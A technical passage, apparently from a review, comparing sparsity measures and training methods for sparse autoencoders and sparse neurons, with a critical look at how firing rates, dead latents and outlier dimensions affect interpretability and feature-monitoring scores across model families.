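A monitor depends on one latent's behaviour across many inputs, which may be a reason to control firing rates directly. An older method does this by penalising the gap between each unit's average activity and a target. The penalty treats the average as a probability, so it doesn't work for modern latents, whose average activity can exceed 1.

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest few per cent of each unit's activations in a batch. With a batch of 100 images and a rate of 5%, each unit keeps its five largest activations. Every unit gets some training on every batch, which prevents dead units. But they turned the rule off after training, so a unit won't necessarily fire on 5% of inputs in use.

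Tests on images of handwritten digits compared several limits on how often each unit could be active. With a loose limit, the units learned tiny local marks that did little to help recognise digits. A tighter limit produced longer pen strokes and better classification. When the limit was too tight, the units responded to overall shapes instead of parts. So even when training controls lifetime sparseness directly, increasing it helps only up to a point.

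Ayonrinde's Feature Choice method also fixes how many tokens each latent fires on, but allows common latents and rare ones. In public dictionaries, firing rates roughly followed Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. If we rank latents from most to least common, the firing rate of the latent at rank $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i + 6.8}.$$

The most common latent then fires about 1,300 times as often as the one ranked 10,000th. Forcing every latent to fire equally often, instead of at these unequal rates, made the dictionary more than 10% worse at preserving the language model's predictions. This supports the earlier argument against equal firing rates.

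Feature Choice produces no dead latents, but only because it assigns each latent a quota of activations per batch. A lighthouse latent must therefore fire even when a batch contains nothing about lighthouses. A monitor would need a threshold to remove these forced activations.

A gentler approach is to adjust each latent's bias, the constant added to its score, until it fires about as often as intended. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that such a method recovers the true concepts in data that fit their statistical model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, their practical version matched TopK's tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, and its latents were more consistent between training runs.

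### Equal L0 with different firing rates

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 have the same mean firing rate, but their typical latents can fire at very different rates. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder* compared ordinary training at $k = 128$ with a version that also had to reconstruct each input from only its strongest latent, its two strongest, and so on up to 128. The second version's firing rates were skewed towards lower values. Since the mean was the same, a minority of its latents must have fired more often.

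In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of dictionary for GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32. The first was an ordinary TopK SAE. The second, their own gradient SAE, also uses each latent's effect on the model's prediction to choose which latents to keep. The third, an end-to-end SAE, is trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. In samples of latents, the median firing rates were 0.43% for TopK, 0.24% for the gradient SAE and 1.10% for the end-to-end SAE.

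The gradient SAE looks sparsest by its median, but it had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the other two SAEs. It had fewer that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens. Researchers who want rare latents could therefore prefer a different design from researchers who want to avoid dense ones, even though all three have the same L0.

With an L0 of 32, at most 2,909 latents can fire on 1.10% of tokens or more, so 1.10% can't be the median firing rate of any dictionary with more than about 5,800 latents. The sample probably contained too many common latents.

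Three people also judged whether 384 latents from these designs each had a single meaning. They rated the gradient SAE and TopK about equally, even though the median TopK latent fired nearly twice as often. They rated the end-to-end SAE slightly lower. The designs differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about firing rate, but it fits the earlier finding that how rarely a feature fires barely predicts whether people can understand it.

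### Feature starvation

Training can also leave many latents dead, which Chaudhry and colleagues call feature starvation. If a latent's score is negative on every input, its activation is always zero and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so training has no signal to revive it.

Dead latents can make the living ones look denser. Ayonrinde cites dictionaries with 16 million latents in which about 90% were dead without countermeasures and 7% with them. At the same L0, the average firing rate of living latents would be about 9.3 times as high in the first case as in the second.

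The usual remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss. The dictionary reconstructs an input as normal, then uses only dead latents to approximate the remaining error, which gives those latents a training signal. Ayonrinde extends this to latents that still fire but much less often than Zipf's law predicts, to try to keep them from dying.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the deeper cause is overlap between dictionary directions. When two directions are nearly the same, a tiny change in the input can switch the best sparse code from one latent to the other. The one-layer encoder struggles to learn such abrupt changes. In synthetic data with 1,024 directions, few latents died when there was little overlap, but 97.7% of TopK latents died at an L0 of 16 when the overlap was heavy.

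Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE, combines two penalties. An L1 penalty is weaker for latents with high average activity, to reduce shrinkage, and stronger for inactive ones. A penalty on squared activations makes the best code change more smoothly. This cut the share of dead latents in the synthetic test to 40.9%. The results on language models were more mixed:

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
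|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

At an L0 of 128 in Pythia-70M, the most active tenth of latents accounted for 86.1% of all activation with TopK and 48.2% with the elastic net. The Gini index was 0.903 with TopK and 0.670 with the elastic net. The index measures dispersal, which is how evenly total activity is spread across latents, so the high TopK value doesn't mean that individual TopK latents fired less often.

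Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even activity to stronger penalties on very active latents, but their formula applies weaker L1 penalties to those latents. The penalty on squared activations is a more plausible cause, because it falls most heavily on large values.

The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because none of the dictionaries used an auxiliary loss, which TopK usually relies on. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether people could interpret the latents. Using more of the dictionary could help a monitor by giving rare concepts their own latents, but these results don't show that it does.

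### Adding a sparsity penalty to TopK

TopK was meant to make sparsity penalties unnecessary. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested whether one could still help. They trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on three image models, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128, and compared each with otherwise identical versions that had one of two penalties:

- **A penalty on unselected latents** pushes down the activations that TopK is about to discard, which encourages a latent to stay near zero unless it is among the strongest.
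- **A ratio penalty** lowers the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm on each input. This is the ratio in Hoyer's formula, so the penalty directly raises a form of population sparseness.

Both penalties apply before the TopK step, and only to latents selected at least once in the batch. Other latents are excluded because they get no reconstruction signal to offset the penalty. When the penalties were applied to all latents, the number of dead latents in one CLIP dictionary rose from 40 to 2,514.

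The main outcome was the monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent look alike. If $w_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ according to an image model, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}.$$

Jacquier and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a latent's firings that come from its most common image class. This is the latent's precision as a detector for that class. The table gives averages for the photo collection ImageNet at $k = 32$:

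| Image model | Score | No penalty | Penalty on unselected latents | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Class purity | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | Class purity | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| Supervised ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| Supervised ViT | Class purity | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

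These dictionaries have the same $k$ and similar reconstruction quality, but their latents differ in precision. The ratio penalty concentrated each input's activation in fewer latents. The other penalty barely changed the activations that TopK kept, yet it improved both scores more. Making each input's activations sparser was therefore not the best way to make the latents better detectors.

The researchers chose each penalty's strength to maximise monosemanticity on validation images, then measured monosemanticity on separate test images. The ratio penalty tended to create more dead latents, and it gave almost no benefit on SigLIP2. The researchers tested only image models and ordinary TopK, so we don't know whether the gains carry over to language models or to BatchTopK.

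It is also unclear whether people would notice the smaller gains. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), who introduced the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, showed people the top images for two latents and asked which set looked more alike. People chose the set from the higher-scoring latent 79% of the time overall, but only 55.7% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the average gains from the penalties are smaller than 0.1, although some latents could have improved much more.

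### Scores that rise as k falls

Pach and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents were generally more monosemantic when $k$ was smaller. But at $k = 1$ the dictionary explained only 31.3% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 74.9% at $k = 50$. They chose $k = 20$ as a compromise.

Class purity also falls as $k$ rises, and firing rates can explain much of the drop. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation images. With 8,192 latents and $k = 32$, the average latent fires on 0.39% of images, so a latent that fires at that rate can have a purity of at most 0.26. The limits for $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ are 0.13 and 0.064. The ViT dictionaries without a penalty averaged 0.244, 0.127 and 0.065. (An average can slightly exceed the limit because rarer latents have higher limits.) Lowering $k$ raised purity by about as much as we would expect from the firing rates alone,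 whereas the penalties raised purity at the same $k$.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a coherence score that needs neither labels nor a separate image model. For each latent, they take pairs of images that activate it above its average, and for each image they list all the latents that are above their own averages. The score is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over pairs. A latent for birds' wings should score well if latents for beaks and feathers usually fire alongside it.

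With TopK, this score was clearly higher at $k = 10$ than at 32 or 64. But part of the rise is built in. Both lists always include the latent being scored, and neither can have more than $k$ entries, so the score can't be lower than

$$\frac{1}{2k - 1}.$$

This minimum is 0.053 at $k = 10$ and 0.008 at $k = 64$. The difference is large compared with the average of 0.084 for one of the paper's dictionaries.

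BatchTopK's scores were lower and varied less with $k$. For CLIP and BLIP2, this may be because the dictionaries trained at $k = 10$ had many more than ten latents active on test images. The comparison may therefore reflect their actual L0 more than the merits of the two designs.

Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge another weakness of the score. Latents that fire together for no meaningful reason can raise it. In the extreme case of pseudosparseness, where the same latents fire on every image, all of those latents would get a perfect score. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the images that activate a latent vary. Neither the score nor this check measures recall, so a latent could do well on both and still fail to fire on most images of its concept.

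## How do the training objective and family of the underlying model change the scores?

A model's training objective can change how easily people understand its features, even when dictionaries for different models have the same L0. The objective can also change Hoyer, kurtosis and Treves–Rolls scores in ways that have little to do with how useful any feature would be to a monitor. These effects are hard to separate because models from different families also differ in size, training data and typical activation strength.

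### Six vision models with the same L0

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to name the objects in labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose models that serve as a base for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

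For each model, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary with $k = 38$. They picked the three latents that mattered most for classifying each of 559 varied images, which gave 545 to 1,305 distinct latents per model. Participants saw the nine images that activated a latent most, heatmaps of where it fired on them, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the latent to fire on a new image or described it in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

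| Model | Localizability (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 76.6% |

The localizability score is based on the clicks. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the latent's top images according to a separate image-and-text model, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same latent. ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three measures.

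L0 was 38 in every dictionary, so it couldn't reflect any of these differences. The average firing rate doesn't explain them either. Five of the dictionaries had 7,680 latents, so their average latent fired on 0.49% of patches. The ViT-S dictionary had half as many, so its average latent fired twice as often, yet people understood its latents at least as well as those of the foundation models.

A different measure did track the results. Colin and colleagues computed the Hoyer score of each latent's heatmaps, which is high when the latent responds to a small part of the image, and averaged it over each model's latents. Across the six models, this average had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. (The paper labels these as rank correlations, but six models without ties can only have rank correlations of 1, 0.94, 0.89 and so on, so they are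 probably ordinary correlations.)

With only six models, the rough 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.38 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.91 and from 0.03 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.82. The models also differed in other ways. For example, interpretability correlated at 0.84–0.85 with how closely a model's broad categories matched human judgments of similarity. Models whose categories resemble ours might also happen to have more focal features, and six averages are too few to tell whether the categories or the focal features explain the differences in interpretability.

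Training a model to produce local features may itself raise its localizability. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such features, and its localizability was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. But the two models differ in other ways, so a better test would add or remove only the part of the objective that encourages locality.

### Could the scoring have produced the correlation?

Focal features might get higher localizability scores just because of how the test works. The test converts the heatmap value at the clicked point to a percentile among the image's pixels, then rescales it so that the heatmap's average value scores 50 and its highest value scores 100. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, for instance, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75.

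This actually works slightly against focal features. If the average lies at percentile $q$, written as a fraction, a random click has an expected score of

$$75 - 50q.$$

In a focal heatmap, a few high values pull the average above most pixel values. Random clicks would score 35 if the average were at the 80th percentile and 45 if it were at the 60th. So focal features scored better even though random clicks would score lower on them.

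The written descriptions may also favor focal latents, because participants saw the heatmaps, and a focal heatmap shows exactly which object to describe. The plausibility score then used small crops around the point where the latent responded most, which could miss much of what a diffuse latent responds to. Scoring with full images made little difference to the results, so the crops don't seem to be the main source of any such advantage, though the help participants got from focal heatmaps could be.

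A second measure of locality also did less well. Colin and colleagues measured how much each heatmap could be compressed, since a heatmap with one compact bright region needs less storage than one with scattered spots. More interpretable models tended to have heatmaps that compressed better, but the correlation was statistically significant only for agreement. The measure is also flawed because a completely uniform heatmap compresses well.

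### Focal within an image, rare across images

The Hoyer score of a heatmap measures how one latent's response is spread over a single image, and only for images that activate the latent strongly. It does not measure lifetime or population sparseness.

Suppose every image has 196 patches, as in five of the six models. Latent A fires on one patch of every image. Latent B fires on all 196 patches of one image in 196 and on no others. Each is active on 0.51% of patches, so if both fire at a fixed strength and each patch counts as an input, they have identical firing rates, Hoyer scores and kurtosis. But within an image where both fire, A's heatmap has a Hoyer score of 1 and B's has a score of 0.

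B might be an excellent detector of ocean scenes. A fires on every image, so its firing can't be used to distinguish between images, but it could still help locate something within one, such as the centre of the main object. Locality is therefore a promising predictor of whether people can point to or describe a feature, but it isn't evidence that the feature detects a concept precisely.

The study also excluded latents that fired on more than 10% of patches, which removed roughly 7–90 candidates per model. It therefore didn't measure whether people can understand these dense latents, and a model with many of them could look more interpretable than it is.

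These results are consistent with the earlier finding that how often a vision unit is silent barely predicts how well people understand it. The earlier analysis compared units within each model, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages across models. A property can differ on average between a model whose features are easy to understand and one whose features are hard, without predicting which features are easier within either model. The new study has heatmaps and clicks for hundreds of latents in each model, so researchers could use the same data to test whether locality also predicts understanding within a model.

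Part of the disagreement could also come from the older test, in which people chose between two images after seeing strong and weak examples. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should have made the task nearly impossible. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. After subtracting these baselines, ViT-B/32 looks more interpretable than ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower. This shortcut could also hide a relationship between sparsity and interpretability within a model if it helps more with some units than with others.

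The models ranked differently by recurrence. The researchers retrained each dictionary once and counted a latent as recurring if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.5, a looser threshold than the usual 0.7. DINOv2 had the most recurring latents but the lowest localizability. Across the six models, the rank correlation between recurrence and localizability is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Considering only recurring latents changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

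### Are language models sparser on unfamiliar inputs?

A model's sparsity scores also depend on how familiar it is with the inputs. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, examined the activation vector that the last layer of a language model produces at the end of a prompt. Their main measure was top-$k$ energy, the share of the vector's squared length that lies in its largest $k$% of entries:

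$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{largest } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

This is a form of population sparseness, measured across the model's own dimensions instead of a dictionary's latents. The study also used the Hoyer score and effective rank, which estimates the share of dimensions that carry most of the energy. By all three measures, activations became more concentrated when maths problems were harder, when multiple-choice questions had more options, when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, and when the context was longer.

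The trend is clear for averages but weak for individual inputs. Across the five difficulty levels in a set of 500 maths problems, every measure had a correlation stronger than 0.89 with difficulty. But on a much larger set, the correlation between a problem's difficulty and its top-5% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty explained only 2% and 7% of the variation. In the eighth layer of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative. Someone monitoring this score would therefore learn little about whether a particular problem was hard, and would need to measure the score at the last layer.

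Difficulty is also confounded with other changes to the prompt. Adding answer options or context makes the prompt longer. In another experiment, a question about the colour of mangoes followed a true sentence about bananas, a false one, or a single random word. The top 5% of dimensions held 57%, 60% and 76% of the energy, respectively. The random word makes the prompt strange, but also shorter and less grammatical.

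Jin and colleagues used the sparsity score to choose worked examples about as hard for the model as the problem it had to solve. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of the 500 maths problems, compared with 75.2% for a standard way of choosing examples. The difference of seven problems is too small to show that the score caused the improvement.

### Outlier dimensions

The result could also reflect pseudosparseness, in which the same few dimensions dominate the vector on every input. For example, a vector might have 1,000 dimensions, one of which always has an activation of 30. On a familiar input, the rest follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On an unfamiliar input, their standard deviation falls to 0.7, but nothing else changes.

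| Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Either input, without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5% energy | 62% | 74% | 28% |
| Hoyer | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Excess kurtosis | 222 | 416 | 0 |

All three scores rise on the unfamiliar input because the outlier dimension stays constant while the others weaken, which makes it a larger part of the total. The model hasn't switched to a smaller or more specialised set of features. When we remove the outlier, the difference disappears.

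Some of the real measurements fit this explanation. If activations followed a bell curve, the top 5% of dimensions would hold 28% of the energy. They held 57% on an ordinary prompt, which suggests that a few dimensions already dominate. The sum of absolute activations was 27% lower after the random word than after the true sentence, as we would expect if most dimensions had become weaker. But these are averages, so they can't show whether the same dimensions dominated on every prompt, and the paper doesn't test this. A simple check would be to subtract each dimension's average, or remove the few largest dimensions, and measure the trend again.

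Outliers are a less likely explanation in the small language models that Jin and colleagues trained on an artificial set of facts. In the largest of these models, top-5% energy was 30.3% for facts from its training data and 30.8% for the hardest new ones. Both are close to the 28% that a bell curve would give, so a dominant dimension is unlikely. Familiarity may therefore have a real effect, but the difference was only half a percentage point, and the smaller models didn't show it consistently.

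During training, top-5% energy in the largest model rose from 27.5% to about 32%, then fell back to 27.8%. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model first selecting a few useful features and later spreading what it has learned over more of them. Their mathematical explanation attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, but they trained these models without it, so the explanation can't account for the experiment. The explanation also measures sparsity by average absolute activation, which falls whenever all activations shrink, even if their relative sizes stay the same.

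Kurtosis is good for finding outlier dimensions because a single extreme entry raises it sharply. It also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotated the example's axes at random, the outlier's activation would spread over all 1,000 dimensions and the kurtosis would fall to about zero. The vectors would still carry the same information, because rotation preserves every length and angle. High kurtosis across a model's dimensions therefore shows that its axes are special, but doesn't show that its concepts are rare.

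The optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training, is one possible reason for special axes. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes if the network's design has none. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, which depends on the axes, so it could favour some dimensions over others. So could normalisation layers that learn a separate scale for each dimension. We could estimate the optimiser's contribution by training the same model with each optimiser and comparing the kurtosis of its activations before and after a random rotation.

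If we rotate a model's activations and the directions in its SAE's dictionary together, the raw dimensions change, but every latent fires exactly as before and the loss is unchanged. Comparing latents from two model families is therefore safer than comparing the models' raw dimensions, although a very large outlier can still distort what the dictionary learns.

### Language models with sparse neurons

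We can build a language model whose neurons are already sparse, instead of finding sparse features after training. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models of this kind to write children's stories. Each model had five layers, and each layer contained a block of neurons with the TopK rule that many dictionaries use. In the main model, at most eight of a block's 8,192 neurons could be active on any token, which limits the average firing rate to 0.1%.

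The researchers compared it with ordinary dense models. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in each model, a language model used an automatically generated description of the neuron to decide which of 20 new passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would give a score of about 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
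| Dense, same prediction quality as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width is the most informative. Extra width seems to make neurons somewhat easier to describe even without a sparsity rule, but it doesn't explain most of the sparse model's advantage. The researchers inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand, and all responded to something recognisable, such as words for planning or loud noises.

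This is much stronger evidence for sparsity than the comparisons of dictionaries at different L0. Those dictionaries were all sparse, whereas here the alternative had no sparsity limit. Going from dense to sparse may help a lot even if going from sparse to slightly sparser doesn't.

Some of the TopK model's advantage could come from weak activations, which are often hard to predict from a description. TopK sets them to zero, while in a dense model they count as firings. The test picked active passages in proportion to activation strength, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A fairer test for monitoring would give each dense neuron a threshold that makes it fire as rarely as a sparse one. If dense neurons then scored nearly as well, we could get most of the benefit by raising a threshold instead of training a new model.

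Sparse neurons also have a cost. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same prediction quality. Within the sparse models, the cost of extra sparsity was lower. The researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and $K$ is the number that can be active. According to this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. But the largest network also had 22.9% dead neurons at $K = 8$, and children's stories contain few of the abstract concepts that someone might want to monitor. All the models used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show whether the same neurons would appear after retraining.

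### Can an SAE recover neurons that are already sparse?

The sparse model also allows a rare check on dictionaries trained on real text, because the output of each neuron block is exactly a sum of up to eight known directions, one per active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on this output with the correct number of latents, 8,192, and the correct L0 of 8. They then looked for the latent whose direction was most similar to each neuron's.

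The average best similarity between the SAE's latents and the neurons was 0.465. Random directions would give about 0.24 with this many latents and dimensions, so the SAE had learned something about the neurons, but most of its latents were not close copies of them. Choosing the right L0 for a dictionary of the right width was enough to recover the concepts in synthetic data, but these results show that it may not be enough for directions that a language model has learned.

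A transcoder matched the neurons much better than the SAE did. It has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a block's output from the block's *input* instead of reconstructing the output from itself. With the same width and L0, its average similarity to the neurons was 0.709, and its error was about a quarter of the SAE's. An SAE can use any set of directions that adds up to the right output, while a transcoder also has to compute from the input when each direction is needed. Dictionaries with the same L0 and width can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover a network's own units.

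Korznikov and colleagues next trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block, and it reproduced the sparse block's output fairly accurately. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated mostly in about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron combined activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to a mixture that included words for body parts and expressions of time, so a monitor that read this neuron would have trouble telling the two apart. A network can therefore compute the same function with readable or unreadable neurons, depending on how many neurons it has.

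### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to cause mistakes. One theory is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, because features that share space can interfere with one another. If so, adversarial training should make networks represent fewer features at once. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this by estimating how many features image classifiers used before and after adversarial training.

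They trained an SAE on each layer and computed every latent's share $p_j$ of the total activation over a sample of inputs. The number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\right).$$

$F$ is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares of the activation, and 1 if one latent has all of it. It measures how widely activation is spread across latents, so it doesn't show whether the latents fire on different inputs.

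Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some cases and reduced it in others. On two-class tasks, the number rose to as much as twice its original value, while on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones tended to lose them. In the image network ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while later layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to drop some.

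The counts depend heavily on the dictionary. With a weak sparsity penalty, $F$ kept growing as the researchers added latents, so they recommend comparing networks only with the same SAE settings. Even identical settings may not be enough, because if adversarial training doubled a network's activations, the squared reconstruction error would grow fourfold but the L1 penalty would only double, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. To compare networks fairly, researchers should therefore scale both networks' activations to the same average size before training the SAEs, or adjust $\lambda$ until the SAEs have equal L0.

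The study didn't measure whether people could interpret the features. Earlier research found that adversarially trained networks often have more interpretable features, but these results make it unlikely that a lower feature count fully explains that finding. The results also don't show whether a particular latent detects its concept better after adversarial training.

### Similar sparseness, different tuning

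Two matching sparsity scores can give us little information about individual features, as a comparison with the brain shows. Brain area MSTd responds to optic flow, the pattern of motion that we see as we move. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (Layton and Steinmetz, 2024) compares several models of this area. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole visual field. These were trained to estimate the direction of movement and rotation accurately. Another model used non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique for which Hoyer designed his measure, to reconstruct the motion signals that reach MSTd.

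The convolutional network and the factorisation model had similar, moderate Treves–Rolls scores for lifetime and population sparseness, but their units responded to different things. Most units in the convolutional network were best at distinguishing backward directions of movement, while most MSTd neurons are best at distinguishing forward ones. The factorisation model matched the brain better on most tests, though it estimated movement much less accurately. The models' sparseness scores and accuracy did not indicate which one matched the brain better.

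Dead units make comparisons between these models harder. None of the factorisation model's units were dead, compared with 7% in the basic convolutional network and 98% in a version with an L1 penalty on its weights rather than its activations. Layton and Steinmetz generally excluded dead units from their analyses, which can greatly change a population score. Suppose 2% of a network's units are alive and all of them respond equally to an image. The Treves–Rolls score for that image is 0 if we exclude the dead units and about 0.98 if we include them.

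### Which comparisons across families are fair?

L0 can be compared fairly only when the training rule leaves it free to vary and the dictionaries have the same width. It should also be measured on the same kind of input. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches, while the other five vision models use 196, so an L0 of 38 per patch amounts to about 9,700 firings per image in DINOv2 and 7,400 in the others. A monitor that flags an image when a latent fires on any patch would therefore have more chances to raise a false alarm with DINOv2.

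To compare lifetime Hoyer, Treves–Rolls or kurtosis scores between two models, we should run both on the same inputs, with the same number of inputs for kurtosis, and compare latents with latents or neurons with neurons. Even then, one model's average can be higher just because its dictionary has more very rare latents, so it helps to compare latents with similar firing rates. Ranking features within each model is safer than applying one model's cut-off to another, as it is when predicting recurrence.

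Population scores of raw activations are the least suitable for comparing model families, because outlier dimensions and dead units can change them greatly. They are more useful for comparing inputs within one model, as long as we check whether the same dimensions dominate for every input.

A direct test would be a fairer way to find out which family has better features for monitoring than any of these scores. We could choose a set of concepts, find each model's best latent for each concept on one set of labelled inputs, and measure precision and recall on another set. We would set the thresholds so that both models' latents produce the same number of false alarms, because otherwise a difference in recall could come from the thresholds rather than the features.
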